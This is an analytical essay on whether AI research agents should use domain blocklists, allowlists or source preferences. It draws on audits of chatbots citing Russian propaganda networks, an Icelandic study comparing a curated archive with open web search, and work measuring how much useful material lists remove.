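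Researchers disagree about how much the network affects chatbots. NewsGuard gave ten chatbots 15 false claims, each phrased in three ways, and found that 33% of the 450 answers repeated the claim. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots supported the disinformation. It criticizes NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and counting answers that repeated a claim but flagged it as disinformation.

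The two audits are much closer on links, which a blocklist acts on. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 answers (12%) linked to the network's false stories, while in the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers (8%) referred to its sites. Almost all of the 34 came from Microsoft Copilot, and only four used the links to support a false claim. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, gives a later count with a similar result. The German broadcaster NDR found more than 800,000 articles on the network's German site, but chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries.

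Chatbots may cite older and better-known outlets more often than the Pravda network. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state, many of them under EU sanctions. Even for neutral questions, the figure was 11%. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

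In September 2026, three of six chatbots still provided full summaries with links when Reporters Without Borders asked them for news from RT, Sputnik and similar sanctioned outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Some did so after reading web pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. The testers requested these outlets by name, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary questions lead to them. But three chatbots weren't blocking some of the most obvious candidates for a blocklist, and the outlets didn't need newly registered domains to get past them.

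### New domains

The main objection to blocklists is that a new domain costs little to register, while a maintainer has to find the site, judge it and add it. NewsGuard calls this whack-a-mole, because new sites in Russia's Pravda network could appear the day after a developer blocked all the existing ones. *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that the network launched domains for almost every EU country before the 2024 European elections. The network registered similar sites before Georgia's election that October. A blocklist a few weeks out of date would have missed these sites when voters were most likely to ask about them.

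The network later began to regroup under one domain, news-pravda.com, with 140 subdomains for more than 83 countries and regions. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's matching rules, a single blocklist entry would cover all the subdomains. But NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that the network was constantly adding new domains, so that entry may not be enough for long.

Changing domains may also have a drawback, because web crawlers can take time to find a new site. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the network, although the network's English site had been growing since 2023. A year later it held about 40,000 in English. If search engines are also slow to find new sites, a maintainer has some time to find a site before agents start citing it often.

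That delay offers less protection on subjects that reputable sources don't cover, because a new site has no reputable ones to outrank. Researchers call these gaps data voids. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, nearly all references to the Pravda network appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched its stories. Research agents may encounter data voids more often than ordinary chatbots do, because they break a broad question into many specific searches.

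### When the claim survives the block

GDI tested a blocklist on questions of this kind. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream outlets barely cover. For example, Russian state media reported that Russian forces had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. According to GDI this never happened, so mainstream outlets didn't cover it. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of those answers and Claude in 28%.

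GDI then gave Claude a blocklist of 191 sites and compared 34 matched pairs of answers. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the blocklist and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. With only 34 pairs, GDI could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the blocklist clearly didn't solve the problem, and GDI calls such lists a "partial solution".

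Copies on other sites are one likely reason. NewsGuard had warned that blocking the Pravda network would leave the original sources of its claims unblocked. Blocking the original sources can also miss copies of their articles. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted on azerbaycan.com when asked questions in Italian, Spanish and German. A blocklist entry for RT's own domain wouldn't block that page.

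The model may also have learned the claim in training. When DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 RT article about alleged US biolabs in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. But DFRLab couldn't get the same model to reproduce articles from another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the campaign's pages. Training is also unlikely to explain claims as recent as the one about Volnoye, which dates from July 2026.

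A blocklist can make a report harder to judge if the claim stays but the citation changes. Many readers would recognize a link to Sputnik and be suspicious of the claim, but a repost on an unfamiliar site wouldn't alert them. In the ChatGPT example, the reposted article looked authoritative because it appeared next to verified sources.

### Adding other checks

Supporters of blocklists can reply that a list can be combined with other filters. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a system that combined ratings of 35,000 publishers with a continuously updated feed of debunked claims. The system used the ratings to keep unreliable publishers out of its answers. If a question or answer matched a claim in the feed, the model received NewsGuard's rebuttal. On 30 prompts about Russian false claims, the system repeated none of the claims,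 while ten leading chatbots repeated them 20% of the time.

The idea is sensible because the feed can catch a false claim on a domain that nobody has listed yet, but the test is much less convincing. NewsGuard sells both datasets and tested them on the kind of claim it already tracks, so the data given to the model could already contain the answer. NewsGuard also didn't test the two filters separately, and the publisher ratings may have contributed little. The feed would still miss a false claim that no fact-checker has examined.

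Another option is to have a language model screen each page before the agent uses it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that screening every retrieved page would increase costs by 33% to 61%, while screening only user-generated pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%. They didn't measure how many bad pages the model would catch. Cheaper statistical tests for suspicious text performed poorly. Counting how many sites agree can't replace screening, because the Pravda network publishes the same claim on many sites that appear independent. A blocklist that recorded which sites belong to the same network would help, since the agent could then treat them as one source.

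A check on attribution would address a different failure, in which a model repeats propaganda without saying where it came from. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda group under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their source. Without blocking anything, a program could compare a draft's sources with a list of state-linked sites and require the report to identify any that match.

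For some outlets, a clear label is better than a block. A report on Russian war propaganda may need to cite RT as evidence of what RT published, and GDI considers such citations acceptable if the answer names the source and puts its claims in context. Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies either block state-attributed sources or label them clearly. Sites that copy other outlets' material, like those in the Pravda network, are easier to block because an agent can instead cite the ministry or broadcaster that made the original statement.

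## The case for preferring good sources without banning any

Whether RT is an acceptable source depends on what a report uses it for, as it does for more ordinary sites. In the Icelandic study *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, one reviewer objected to a page an AI system cited for facts, then called the same page very appropriate in an answer about the state of public debate. A domain list can't make that distinction, because it allows or blocks the site for both purposes.

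On this view, an agent should search the whole web, judge each page against the claim it would support, and tell the reader how good the evidence is. Such an agent can use an obscure site when the well-known ones have no answer, and it can distrust a bad site that nobody has blocked yet. But a preference doesn't guarantee that the agent will use good sources. It works only if models can judge sources and act on their judgments, and the evidence that they can judge sources is more encouraging than the evidence that they act on those judgments.

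### Which sources suit which questions

Seo and colleagues judged suitability using a table that scores each combination of a cited page's subject and type of publisher from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counting as unsuitable. Wikis and forums score 5 for code, because programmers treat sites like Stack Overflow as authorities, but 1 for medicine. In shopping, travel and everyday subjects, every type of source scores at least 3 and so counts as suitable. By these scores, blocking forums would improve a medical report but harm one about programming.

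Experts largely agree with the table. Ten specialists per subject, 100 in all, rated the combinations in their own field, and their consensus always differed from the table by less than two points. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, sorted the pages into subjects and types. Across the study's five sorting and grading tasks, its agreement with human annotators had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.79 and 0.88.

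A second table compares what the user wants with what the page is for:

| The user wants | Promotion | Neutral information | Instructions | News or study report | Discussion | Opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fact | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| An explanation | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Instructions | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A comparison | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A view on a contested question | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

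An opinion column scores as badly as an advertisement when the user wants a fact but is the best source when the user wants an opinion. Ten researchers in information science and retrieval rated all 30 combinations, and their consensus scores again all differed from the table's by less than two points.

Only 5.1% of citations failed this second test, since most cited pages were written to inform. Suitability was the larger problem, especially in medicine, law and finance, where 38.3% of citations came from unsuitable types of source, compared with 21.1% in other subjects. Part of that gap arises because the table is deliberately stricter about high-stakes subjects.

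Both tables rate types of page, so an agent should treat the score as a starting point and revise it after reading the page.

### Stating a preference in the prompt

The simplest way to apply a preference is to state it in the task description. Parallel advises customers who merely favor some sources to do this in the objective, its plain-language description of the task, with a phrase such as "prefer official documentation". Parallel warns in its documentation that lists of included and excluded domains "can significantly reduce result quality" by removing relevant pages. It advises using them only when absolutely necessary, such as for work under compliance rules, tasks that require a single known publisher, or sources that the customer must block. Parallel publishes no measurements with this advice to show how much lists reduce quality or how closely its system follows a stated preference.

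The Icelandic researchers did measure how closely a model follows such a request. In April 2026, while preparing a public service that answers questions about the European Union, they put 287 questions to Gemini 3 Pro twice. In one run, the prompt listed nearly 100 domains, including EU institutions, Icelandic ministries, statistics offices and news outlets, and told the model to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and social media. The model could use other reputable sources for material that the listed ones didn't cover. The prompt in the other run left out these instructions. Of the 574 requests, 549 completed.

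| | With the section | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed requests | 275 | 274 |
| Citations | 1,183 | 1,330 |
| Share of citations to listed domains | 21% | 12% |
| Citations to Vísir, a news portal | 107 | 121 |
| Citations to RÚV, the public broadcaster | 50 | 50 |

Even when the model was given the list, roughly four in five of its citations went to unlisted sites. Based on the percentages, citations to listed domains rose from about 160 to about 250, while the rest fell from about 1,170 to about 935. The model did respond to the request, but far too little for anyone who needs most of a report's evidence to come from approved sites. The list's own effect may have been even smaller, because the second run also dropped the general advice about blogs and opinion columns.

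Many of the off-list citations were probably fine, however. The list omits RÚV, the most widely used news source in Iceland, and Vísir, a mainstream portal that publishes both news and opinion pieces from the public. These two sites account for 157 citations in the run with the list, or about one in six of the off-list ones. The news outlets on the list publish mainly in English, so a model asked what Icelandic politicians had argued would often have to look elsewhere, as the prompt allowed.

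Citations to listed sites can also be weak. The list includes English Wikipedia, which the prompt describes as suitable only for orientation, and the researchers' matching rule would count a citation to it as compliance. No expert reviewed the citations from either run, so the experiment measures compliance with the list but doesn't show whether the preference improved the evidence. In the version prepared for launch, which used a near-identical prompt, experts objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-search answers they reviewed.

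That version also never cited RÚV in 287 answers, while the two experimental runs cited it 50 times each. The researchers know of only two differences that could explain this. The experiment required the model to return its citations in a structured format, and it took place a few days apart from the other run. If such small changes can determine whether a model cites a country's main broadcaster, a preference that works in one setup may fail in another.

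### Why the prompt had so little effect

One likely reason is that the model can choose only among the pages its search tool returns. Seo and colleagues found that differences between providers accounted for 96% of the variation in source suitability, and differences between models from the same provider for less than 4%. They attribute this mainly to the providers' search systems. A prompt can change the model's queries, but if the search engine returns ten Icelandic news stories for an Icelandic query, the model has no EU documents to choose from.

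Models do show some preference among the results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents tend to cite domains that rank higher on the Tranco list than their search results do overall. Tranco ranks websites by popularity, and Reddit is among the highest, so the study's interpretation of this as a preference for authority is questionable.

If search is the bottleneck, a preference should work better in the search engine than in a prompt. ChatGPT's option to prioritize chosen sites and Microsoft's ranking controls for Bing both work this way, without banning any sites. The Icelandic result is evidence against relying on a prompt, but we can't infer from it how well these ranking controls perform.

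### Vetting each page before use

A designer can also add a separate step that grades every page the search returns. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built one into DeepResearchGuard, which they describe in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*. Most of the system screens for harmful content, but one part grades ordinary sources. A language model scores each page from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness, then averages the three scores. The model that writes the report receives all the pages along with their scores. Even a page that looks malicious stays in the set, with the minimum score. When the grader has low confidence, the system sends its decision to a person to confirm.

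When a source's scores are simply averaged, timeliness can make up for irrelevance. In a published run on company entertainment, the announcement of a photography contest scored 1 for helpfulness, 2 for authority and 5 for timeliness, for an average of 2.67. A price list from an escape-room supplier was more helpful and equally authoritative, but it averaged only 2.33 because it seemed less current. Requiring a minimum score on each quality would prevent this.

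In the same run, the sources averaged 2.18 for authority, but the system gave the finished report 4 out of 5 for credibility. The user receives both figures, but someone who looked only at the credibility score would think the evidence much stronger than the page scores suggest.

To check the grader, 11 doctoral students in computer science rated 30 pages. The model's average score was 4.02, and the students' was 3.38. Scoring too high would do little harm by itself, because the agent mostly needs scores that put better pages above worse ones. The narrow spread of the model's authority scores is more worrying. Their standard deviation was 0.67, compared with 1.32 for the students' scores, so the model may not separate strong sources from weak ones as sharply as people do. Huang and colleagues report only averages and spreads, so we can't tell whether the model and the students ranked the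 same pages highest.

There is also little evidence that vetting made the reports more reliable. The main results are about blocking harmful content. When the researchers added the system's checks one at a time, the report's credibility score rose mainly when they added the check on the user's request. Page vetting mostly improved coherence. The full system added about five to seven minutes to runs that otherwise took two to five minutes, and page vetting used about half of the checks' tokens (units of text).

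*VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent that scores source quality and also records where sources disagree. The record is useful because two pages can score well and still contradict each other. According to the paper, the agent cannot fully prevent early search results from biasing the report, and *VeriTrace* recommends human checks before anyone uses the output in medicine, law or finance.

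### Grading the sources a report cites

Scores can also help after the report is written, when a buyer compares agents or a reader decides what to trust. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades cited pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity. Each of these counts one and a half times as much toward the overall score as each of the other five, which are freshness, the accountability of the owner, the accountability of the author, the authority of the domain and the clarity of the layout.

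Researchers graded 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. GPT-5 came first with 89 out of 100, and the other 11 systems scored between 78 and 83. GPT-5 led on accuracy, objectivity and all three measures of accountability and authority, but its pages were slightly less relevant than the top results of an ordinary Google search. An overall score doesn't show whether a system favors pages that answer the question directly or pages with better credentials.

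The scores also support judging pages individually. Domain authority correlated with clear ownership, but freshness was almost unrelated to any other quality. A domain's reputation is therefore very weak evidence that a page on it is up to date.

To check these scores, two graduate students graded only 45 pages. Jin and colleagues write that the model's average error stayed within 0.5 points on every quality, but their table lists errors of 0.54 for ownership, 0.56 for relevance and 0.91 for freshness. They also used the same 45 pages to tune the grader, so it may do worse on new ones. The last six systems are less than two points apart, which is too close to rank them confidently. GPT-5's lead is easier to believe because it also had few unsuitable sources in Seo and colleagues' much larger study. One SourceBench author is affiliated with Gensee, whose search tool came third.

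Neither study separated the effect of better sources on answers from the effect of a more capable model. Jin and colleagues conclude that source quality strongly affects answers, and GPT-5 did have the best sources and the best answers on their multi-step questions. But GPT-4o had the fourth-best sources overall and the worst answers, and a more capable model may be better at both finding sources and answering questions.

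Even when an answer is right, source quality still matters to a reader who wants to check the report. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. A quality label beside each citation would have shown readers this difference without removing any page. The Icelandic researchers suggest that an independent body could supply such labels, so that the institution giving the answers doesn't also decide which sources deserve trust. They haven't tested whether readers would act on the labels.

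### Stronger models and repeated checks

Gemini 3 Pro is no longer new, and a more capable model might follow a list of preferred sites more closely. The evidence on this is mostly indirect. In Seo and colleagues' comparison, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku differed by less than two percentage points in their share of unsuitable sources. GPT-5's share was 6.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini's. Turning on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, changed the share by about two points at most. But the prompt in that study included no preference about sources, so these figures show only how models choose by default. A model that chooses carelessly by default might still follow a clear instruction.

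In a SourceBench experiment, reasoning did improve the sources, but with only one of two search tools. With Tavily, the lowest-ranked system in the benchmark, switching from DeepSeek's chat model to its reasoning model raised the sources' factual accuracy from 4.09 to 4.60 and their domain authority from 4.25 to 4.66. With Gensee, both scores fell slightly. In a case study of a laptop-shopping question, the reasoning model detected that Tavily's results did not meet some of the user's requirements and requested another search. If this is typical, stronger models improve a report's sources mainly by searching again, which would help them follow a source preference only when the preferred sites have relevant material.

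A direct test would vary the stated preference and track its effect through each step of the research. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) does this for users' priorities, comparing the agents' queries, the sources those queries returned and the sources the reports cited. The same comparison could be applied to a preference for reliable sources. It would show whether a model failed to look for the preferred sites, looked but didn't find them, or found them and cited something else. The Icelandic experiment couldn't distinguish these cases because it recorded only the final citations. The paper also mentions an earlier finding from the DeepHalluBench benchmark that agents favored evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. That habit may weaken the effect of a preference stated only once, at the start of a long run.

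Repeated checks may be more promising than waiting for better models. The Icelandic prompt allowed unlisted sources only for material that the list didn't cover, and required the model to disclose when it used one. Software could enforce that rule after the first draft. For each off-list citation, a second model would search the preferred sites for the same point and flag the citation for replacement only if it found one. This check would replace a blog's summary of an EU regulation with the regulation itself, but keep RÚV's account of a debate if no listed site had covered it.

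The Icelandic researchers propose a related check: a language model would judge each cited page against explicit criteria while the system prepares the answer. Their reviewers' objections could serve as a test set for it. They expect the check to be worth the extra cost for a public service, though it would mean a second pass over every question. Developers would also need a way to tell whether the final report had improved, and *Autonomous Research Agents* found no benchmark that traces a claim through to its citation, the supporting passage and the reliability of the source.

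## How much useful material a list removes

Every hard restriction blocks some useful pages. The damage depends on whether a permitted page can support the same claim. A list can remove most of the evidence on one question without doing harm, but make another question unanswerable by removing a single page.

### Lost pages and lost questions

Coverage loss can mean lost pages or lost questions. Page loss is the share of useful pages that a list removes. For one question, let *U* be the useful pages on the open web, meaning those that are reliable and help to answer it, and let *A* be the pages that the list permits. Then:

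page loss = 1 − |*U* ∩ *A*| / |*U*|

The vertical bars mean the number of pages in a set, and *U* ∩ *A* is the set of useful pages that are also on the list. Question loss is calculated over a set of questions. It is the share of those with an adequate source on the open web that have none under the list.

Suppose one question has 12 useful pages, and 3 of them are on the allowlist. The list removes 75% of the useful pages, but the agent can still answer the question. Another question has two useful pages, neither of them on the list, so the agent can't answer it. Across the two questions, the list removes 11 of 14 useful pages (79%) and makes one of the two questions (50%) unanswerable.

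A maintainer who watches only page loss could add the wrong sites to this list. Adding the sites that hold the first question's nine missing pages would cut page loss from 79% to 14% but leave the second question unanswerable. Adding a site that holds one of the second question's pages would cut page loss only to 71%, but the agent could then answer both questions if that page is adequate by itself.

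Whether the material a list leaves is adequate depends on the question. One page on a regulator's site can establish when a drug was approved. A report on whether the drug works better than its competitors may need several independent studies, and three pages from that regulator might not be enough.

Research agents often read more than they need, which is another reason not to treat page loss as a measure of harm. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025), a privacy study of what an eavesdropper can learn from the domains an agent visits, also compares the usefulness of reports at different levels of domain coverage. A language model rated the reports 8.55 with all the domains, 8.54 with 10% of them and 7.65 with 2%. A domain list can do more harm than these figures suggest, because it excludes whole types of site. It can remove every page on one point and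 leave ten on another, and a model's rating of the finished text may not reflect the omission.

### An Icelandic archive and the open web

The best evidence on question loss comes from *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, the Icelandic study in which a list of preferred sites in the prompt had little effect. In its main experiment, an expert review, Gemini models answered the same 287 questions about Iceland and the European Union twice, once using only the service's own archive and once using the open web. The archive held about 670 relevant articles that specialists had written between 2011 and 2013.

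The expert reviewers were five social science students with a background in European affairs. They made 551 evaluations of 449 answers, scoring each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagging any cited source they considered unfit.

| | Archive | Open web |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, all evaluations | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Factually accurate, if it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
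| Relevant sources, if it answered the question | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |

The archive failed mostly because it lacked enough information. In 87% of the evaluations where it didn't answer the question, the model had said so, partly because the prompt included that instruction. Similar disclaimers appeared in 70% of all archive answers, which implies that roughly a quarter of them included a disclaimer and still satisfied the reviewer.

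Reviewers assessed both versions on 179 questions. The web version answered 82 that the archive version did not, and the archive version answered 8 that the web version did not. The archive version therefore failed to answer at least 48% of the questions that the web version answered, a minimum that assumes both versions answered all of the other 89.

This estimate doesn't account for whether the web answers had adequate sources, and many cited at least one that a reviewer rejected. Reviewers flagged web sources 110 times, 87 for being untrustworthy and 23 for being irrelevant. These flags applied to about 10% of the 1,088 citations, so a typical flagged answer also had sources that nobody rejected. The estimated loss of questions would be smaller if we counted only web answers with adequate support, but the review doesn't show by how much.

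The reviewers' written comments suggest that a list could have removed some of the bad sources without losing useful material. Of 77 comments on web sources, 17 objected to partisan outlets, 16 to opinion pieces and 15 to secondary reports that the agent could have replaced with the original document. Blocking a partisan site is more likely to remove useful material if no other site has reported a politician's position.

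A reader would have had trouble spotting the weak sources from the text. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90% against 93%), and their hallucination rate was not significantly higher. But reviewers judged only 47% of them publishable, compared with 81% of the others.

The comparison between versions has limits. Archive sources could be flagged only as outdated, while web sources could be flagged only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, so the 6% and 35% don't measure the same thing. The quality scores for successful answers favor the archive partly because they cover only questions the archive had material for. Reviewers also knew which version they were reading, and only 82 answers had more than one reviewer.

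### A small archive or an old one

The archive was selective and more than a decade old, and either could explain its missing answers. The researchers stress its age, because the debate had moved on since 2013. That fits the results for questions about people's positions in the debate, where 59% of evaluations found no answer. But the rate was nearly as high, at 55%, for questions about historical context, which an archive from 2013 should handle best. Questions about the 2026 referendum had the lowest rate, 31%.

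This pattern suggests that the collection's size mattered a good deal. With only 670 articles, it has gaps even on the period it covers. The evidence is suggestive at best, because some of the history questions may concern the years after 2013, and only 12 of the 287 questions were about the referendum.

Age seems to have caused fewer problems when the archive did have an answer. Reviewers flagged an outdated source in only 6% of archive answers, although this was the only fault they could flag.

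An allowlist of live websites would avoid much of this. The preferred domains in the web version's prompt contain far more than 670 pages and gain new ones all the time. The archive's loss of at least 48% is therefore a poor forecast of how much useful material a hard restriction to those domains would remove.

Running the same 287 questions with those domains as a hard restriction would help separate the causes. Comparing the results with those from the open web would show the loss from selecting sites. Comparing them with those from the archive would show the combined loss from using a small collection and not updating it since 2013. To isolate the effect of age, the researchers could also sort the questions by whether a good library could have answered them in 2013.

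The open web version also missed good material. One reviewer noted that the archive had a better source on the Maastricht criteria, the conditions for adopting the euro, than the page the model cited. The researchers had left the archive off the list in the prompt to test other sources. In a live service, the agent could search both the archive and the open web, which would add vetted pages without reducing the number of questions it could answer.

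### More searching rarely replaces missing evidence

An agent that loses its best pages could search for others, but Co-STORM didn't when Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms, and searching more might not have helped.

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran four agents on 200 difficult questions with live web search. A language model judged whether each agent had gathered enough facts to answer. Across the agents, accuracy correlated very strongly with the share of questions for which the agent had enough facts (r = 0.99), but only weakly with the number of searches and page visits (r = 0.12). GLM 5.1 was the most accurate, at 64.0%, with about 65 searches and visits per question, while DeepSeek V4 Pro made 81 and reached 61.5%.

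These correlations are based on only four agents. A standard 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.12 runs from about −0.95 to 0.97, so this experiment can't rule out a strong link, positive or negative, between effort and accuracy. The interval around 0.99 runs from about 0.60 to nearly 1. The model that judged the evidence may also have been more likely to call it sufficient when the agent reached a confident answer.

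A larger experiment by Liu and Zhu is more convincing. They gave six agents 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked the documents that contained enough information to answer the questions. On 366 questions, some agents found this evidence and others did not. Those that found it were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Because this compares agents on the same questions, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap.

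Each question had an average of only 2.9 decisive documents in the collection, so a list could make many such questions unanswerable by excluding two or three sites. The agent might then waste a lot of time. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as correct ones, and in around half or more of them the agent never found a decisive document.

Liu and Zhu didn't remove any documents, so their results are indirect evidence about lists. Their agents usually missed the evidence because they wrote poor queries, whereas an agent under an allowlist might write a perfect query and still not see the page. The questions were also deliberately obscure, and a model could answer more often from memory on a familiar subject.

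### Niche and emerging topics

Niche topics have few useful pages to begin with. The first reports on emerging topics often appear on personal sites, forums and code repositories, or in local newspapers and small trade outlets. The people who maintain an allowlist may never have heard of these sources. A blocklist normally leaves them available unless it covers entire platforms.

Disease outbreaks are one example. *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022* (Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues, 2025) identified 310 outbreaks with no known cause using EPIWATCH, an AI system that scans news and other public sources. No cause was ever reported for about 85% of them. National reporting systems generally track identified diseases, so the researchers think these scattered articles are probably the only public record of such outbreaks.

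One of the outbreaks was in the Argentine province of Tucumán. Between August 18 and 22, 2022, EPIWATCH picked up reports of three hospital patients with pneumonia in both lungs. The provincial health ministry notified the World Health Organization (WHO) on August 29, and the cause, *Legionella* bacteria, was identified on September 3. If someone in the province had asked about the cluster on August 25, an agent limited to WHO and government sites would probably have found nothing.

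However, early reports can lack detail. For 43% of the human outbreaks, the articles didn't describe the symptoms well enough for Honeyman and colleagues to classify the illness. Such an article may be good evidence that people are sick without being much help in identifying the cause.

A list of major newspapers can miss political news in the same way. In September 2022 the *North Shore Leader*, a small weekly on Long Island, questioned how congressional candidate George Santos's reported wealth had grown from almost nothing to as much as $11 million in two years. Few other outlets were covering him at the time, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A tiny paper in Long Island broke the George Santos scandal* (2022). The *New York Times* published its investigation in December. Santos had already won the election by then, according to PBS's *Small local paper uncovered and reported George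 Santos scandal before November election*. An agent restricted to national papers could have written a well-cited profile of Santos that October without mentioning the questions about his wealth.

The weekly drew on Santos's financial disclosure, so an allowlist that included official filings might have preserved some of the evidence. But the agent would have had to open the filings, compare the years and notice that the numbers looked odd, which the weekly had already done.

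In software security, the first public notice of a flaw often appears in the project's own code repository. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) examined 469 security advisories with signs of AI involvement in the fix. Of these, 386 entered GitHub's advisory database through a notice in the project's repository, and 82 through the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Most other advisories from the same period also came through project repositories, so the pattern isn't specific to fixes involving AI.

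Official records can also arrive late or leave out the discussion behind a fix. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) found delays in NVD disclosure for 46% of the flaws it studied. That figure probably overstates the usual rate, because the study chose flaws with drawn-out histories. The study also found that mailing lists and issue trackers often held context missing from official databases. For example, a flaw in the web server Nginx was discussed in the project's issue tracker and later on a Debian mailing list. An agent limited to the NVD could report that the flaw existed but might be unable to explain it.

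The best source on a niche subject may be a personal site. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes erdosproblems.com as an updated record of 1,179 conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A single mathematician runs it, according to *FrontierMath Erdos*. An allowlist of journals and universities would exclude the site, although someone checking whether a particular problem is still open would want to look there first.

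Human researchers face the same choice when they review a field. Many include "grey literature", material published outside peer-reviewed venues, such as blogs and technical reports. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of how people program by giving instructions to AI, relied on it because practitioners often share their experience online instead of in journals. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) similarly describes academic research as a delayed and partial view of emerging practice. A developer's blog is good evidence of what that developer did, but weaker evidence that the method works for others.

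The loss of useful material on an emerging topic can shrink as established outlets begin to cover it. The loss may never shrink for a niche topic or for an outbreak that no authority investigates.

### When declining is better than a weak answer

If an agent has no adequate source, it can decline to answer or rely on a weak one. The better choice depends on how likely the weak source is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose a correct answer has value *b*, a wrong one does harm *h*, and declining has value zero. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, or:

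*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. A forum post might meet that standard on how to reset a router but not on a child's dose of a medicine. Declining also does harm when the reader urgently needs an answer or will turn to something worse, which strengthens the case for answering.

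The agent doesn't know *p*, and it can be especially drawn to an outright claim on a weak page. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that gives research agents misleading evidence, found that agents often accepted an attractive direct answer without checking the underlying records. Their searches tended to be shorter in runs where they adopted a false answer. A bad page can be worse for such an agent than no page, because the agent stops searching when it accepts the page's answer.

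An agent under a narrow list won't necessarily decline when it should. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier research in which large models with too little evidence tended to answer incorrectly instead of declining. *MuninAI* (2026) reports more mixed results from three models answering questions about scientific papers. With simple document retrieval, the models answered only 13% to 50% of the questions, and two of them got at least half of those answers wrong. With a more capable agent setup, they answered 63% to 94% and got only 5% to 10% of those answers wrong. They also declined almost every time the source they needed was missing. Each system should therefore be tested for whether it declines when it should, even though the Icelandic archive version did this well.

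Often the agent has a third option, which is to report the weak source's claim and say that it is unconfirmed. *Beyond early warning* (McKnight, Aboushady and Lane, 2024) describes a similar practice at WHO. International health rules allow WHO to consider unofficial reports, including from social media and newsletters, and it then seeks verification from the affected country. On August 25, an agent could have written that local reports described three pneumonia cases in Tucumán, with no official confirmation. This would have been accurate and useful even if the reports later turned out to be wrong. But an agent can do this only if its restrictions let it see the reports.

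When an agent declines to answer, it should state whether it searched the whole web or only approved sites. Someone deciding whether to keep looking needs to know whether no evidence exists or no approved site covers the question.

### Measuring the loss before adopting a list

Before imposing a list, a designer can run the agent with and without it to estimate the loss of coverage. *What Evidence We Would Miss If We Do Not Use Grey Literature?* (Kamei, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) examines the same kind of loss in human reviews of software engineering research.

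The test needs questions that resemble real use, including some niche and recent ones. If all the questions come from subjects that the approved sites cover well, the loss will look small. The neurology trial is a weak guide to coverage because its questions came from guidelines on the approved sites.

The designer first runs the agent on the open web and saves every page it finds, opens and cites. Someone who knows the subject then identifies the decisive evidence for each main claim and checks that it is reliable. This check is essential because removing unreliable pages is a benefit of the list. Comparing the reliable pages with the list gives a first estimate of how many it would remove and shows which questions are at risk of losing decisive evidence.

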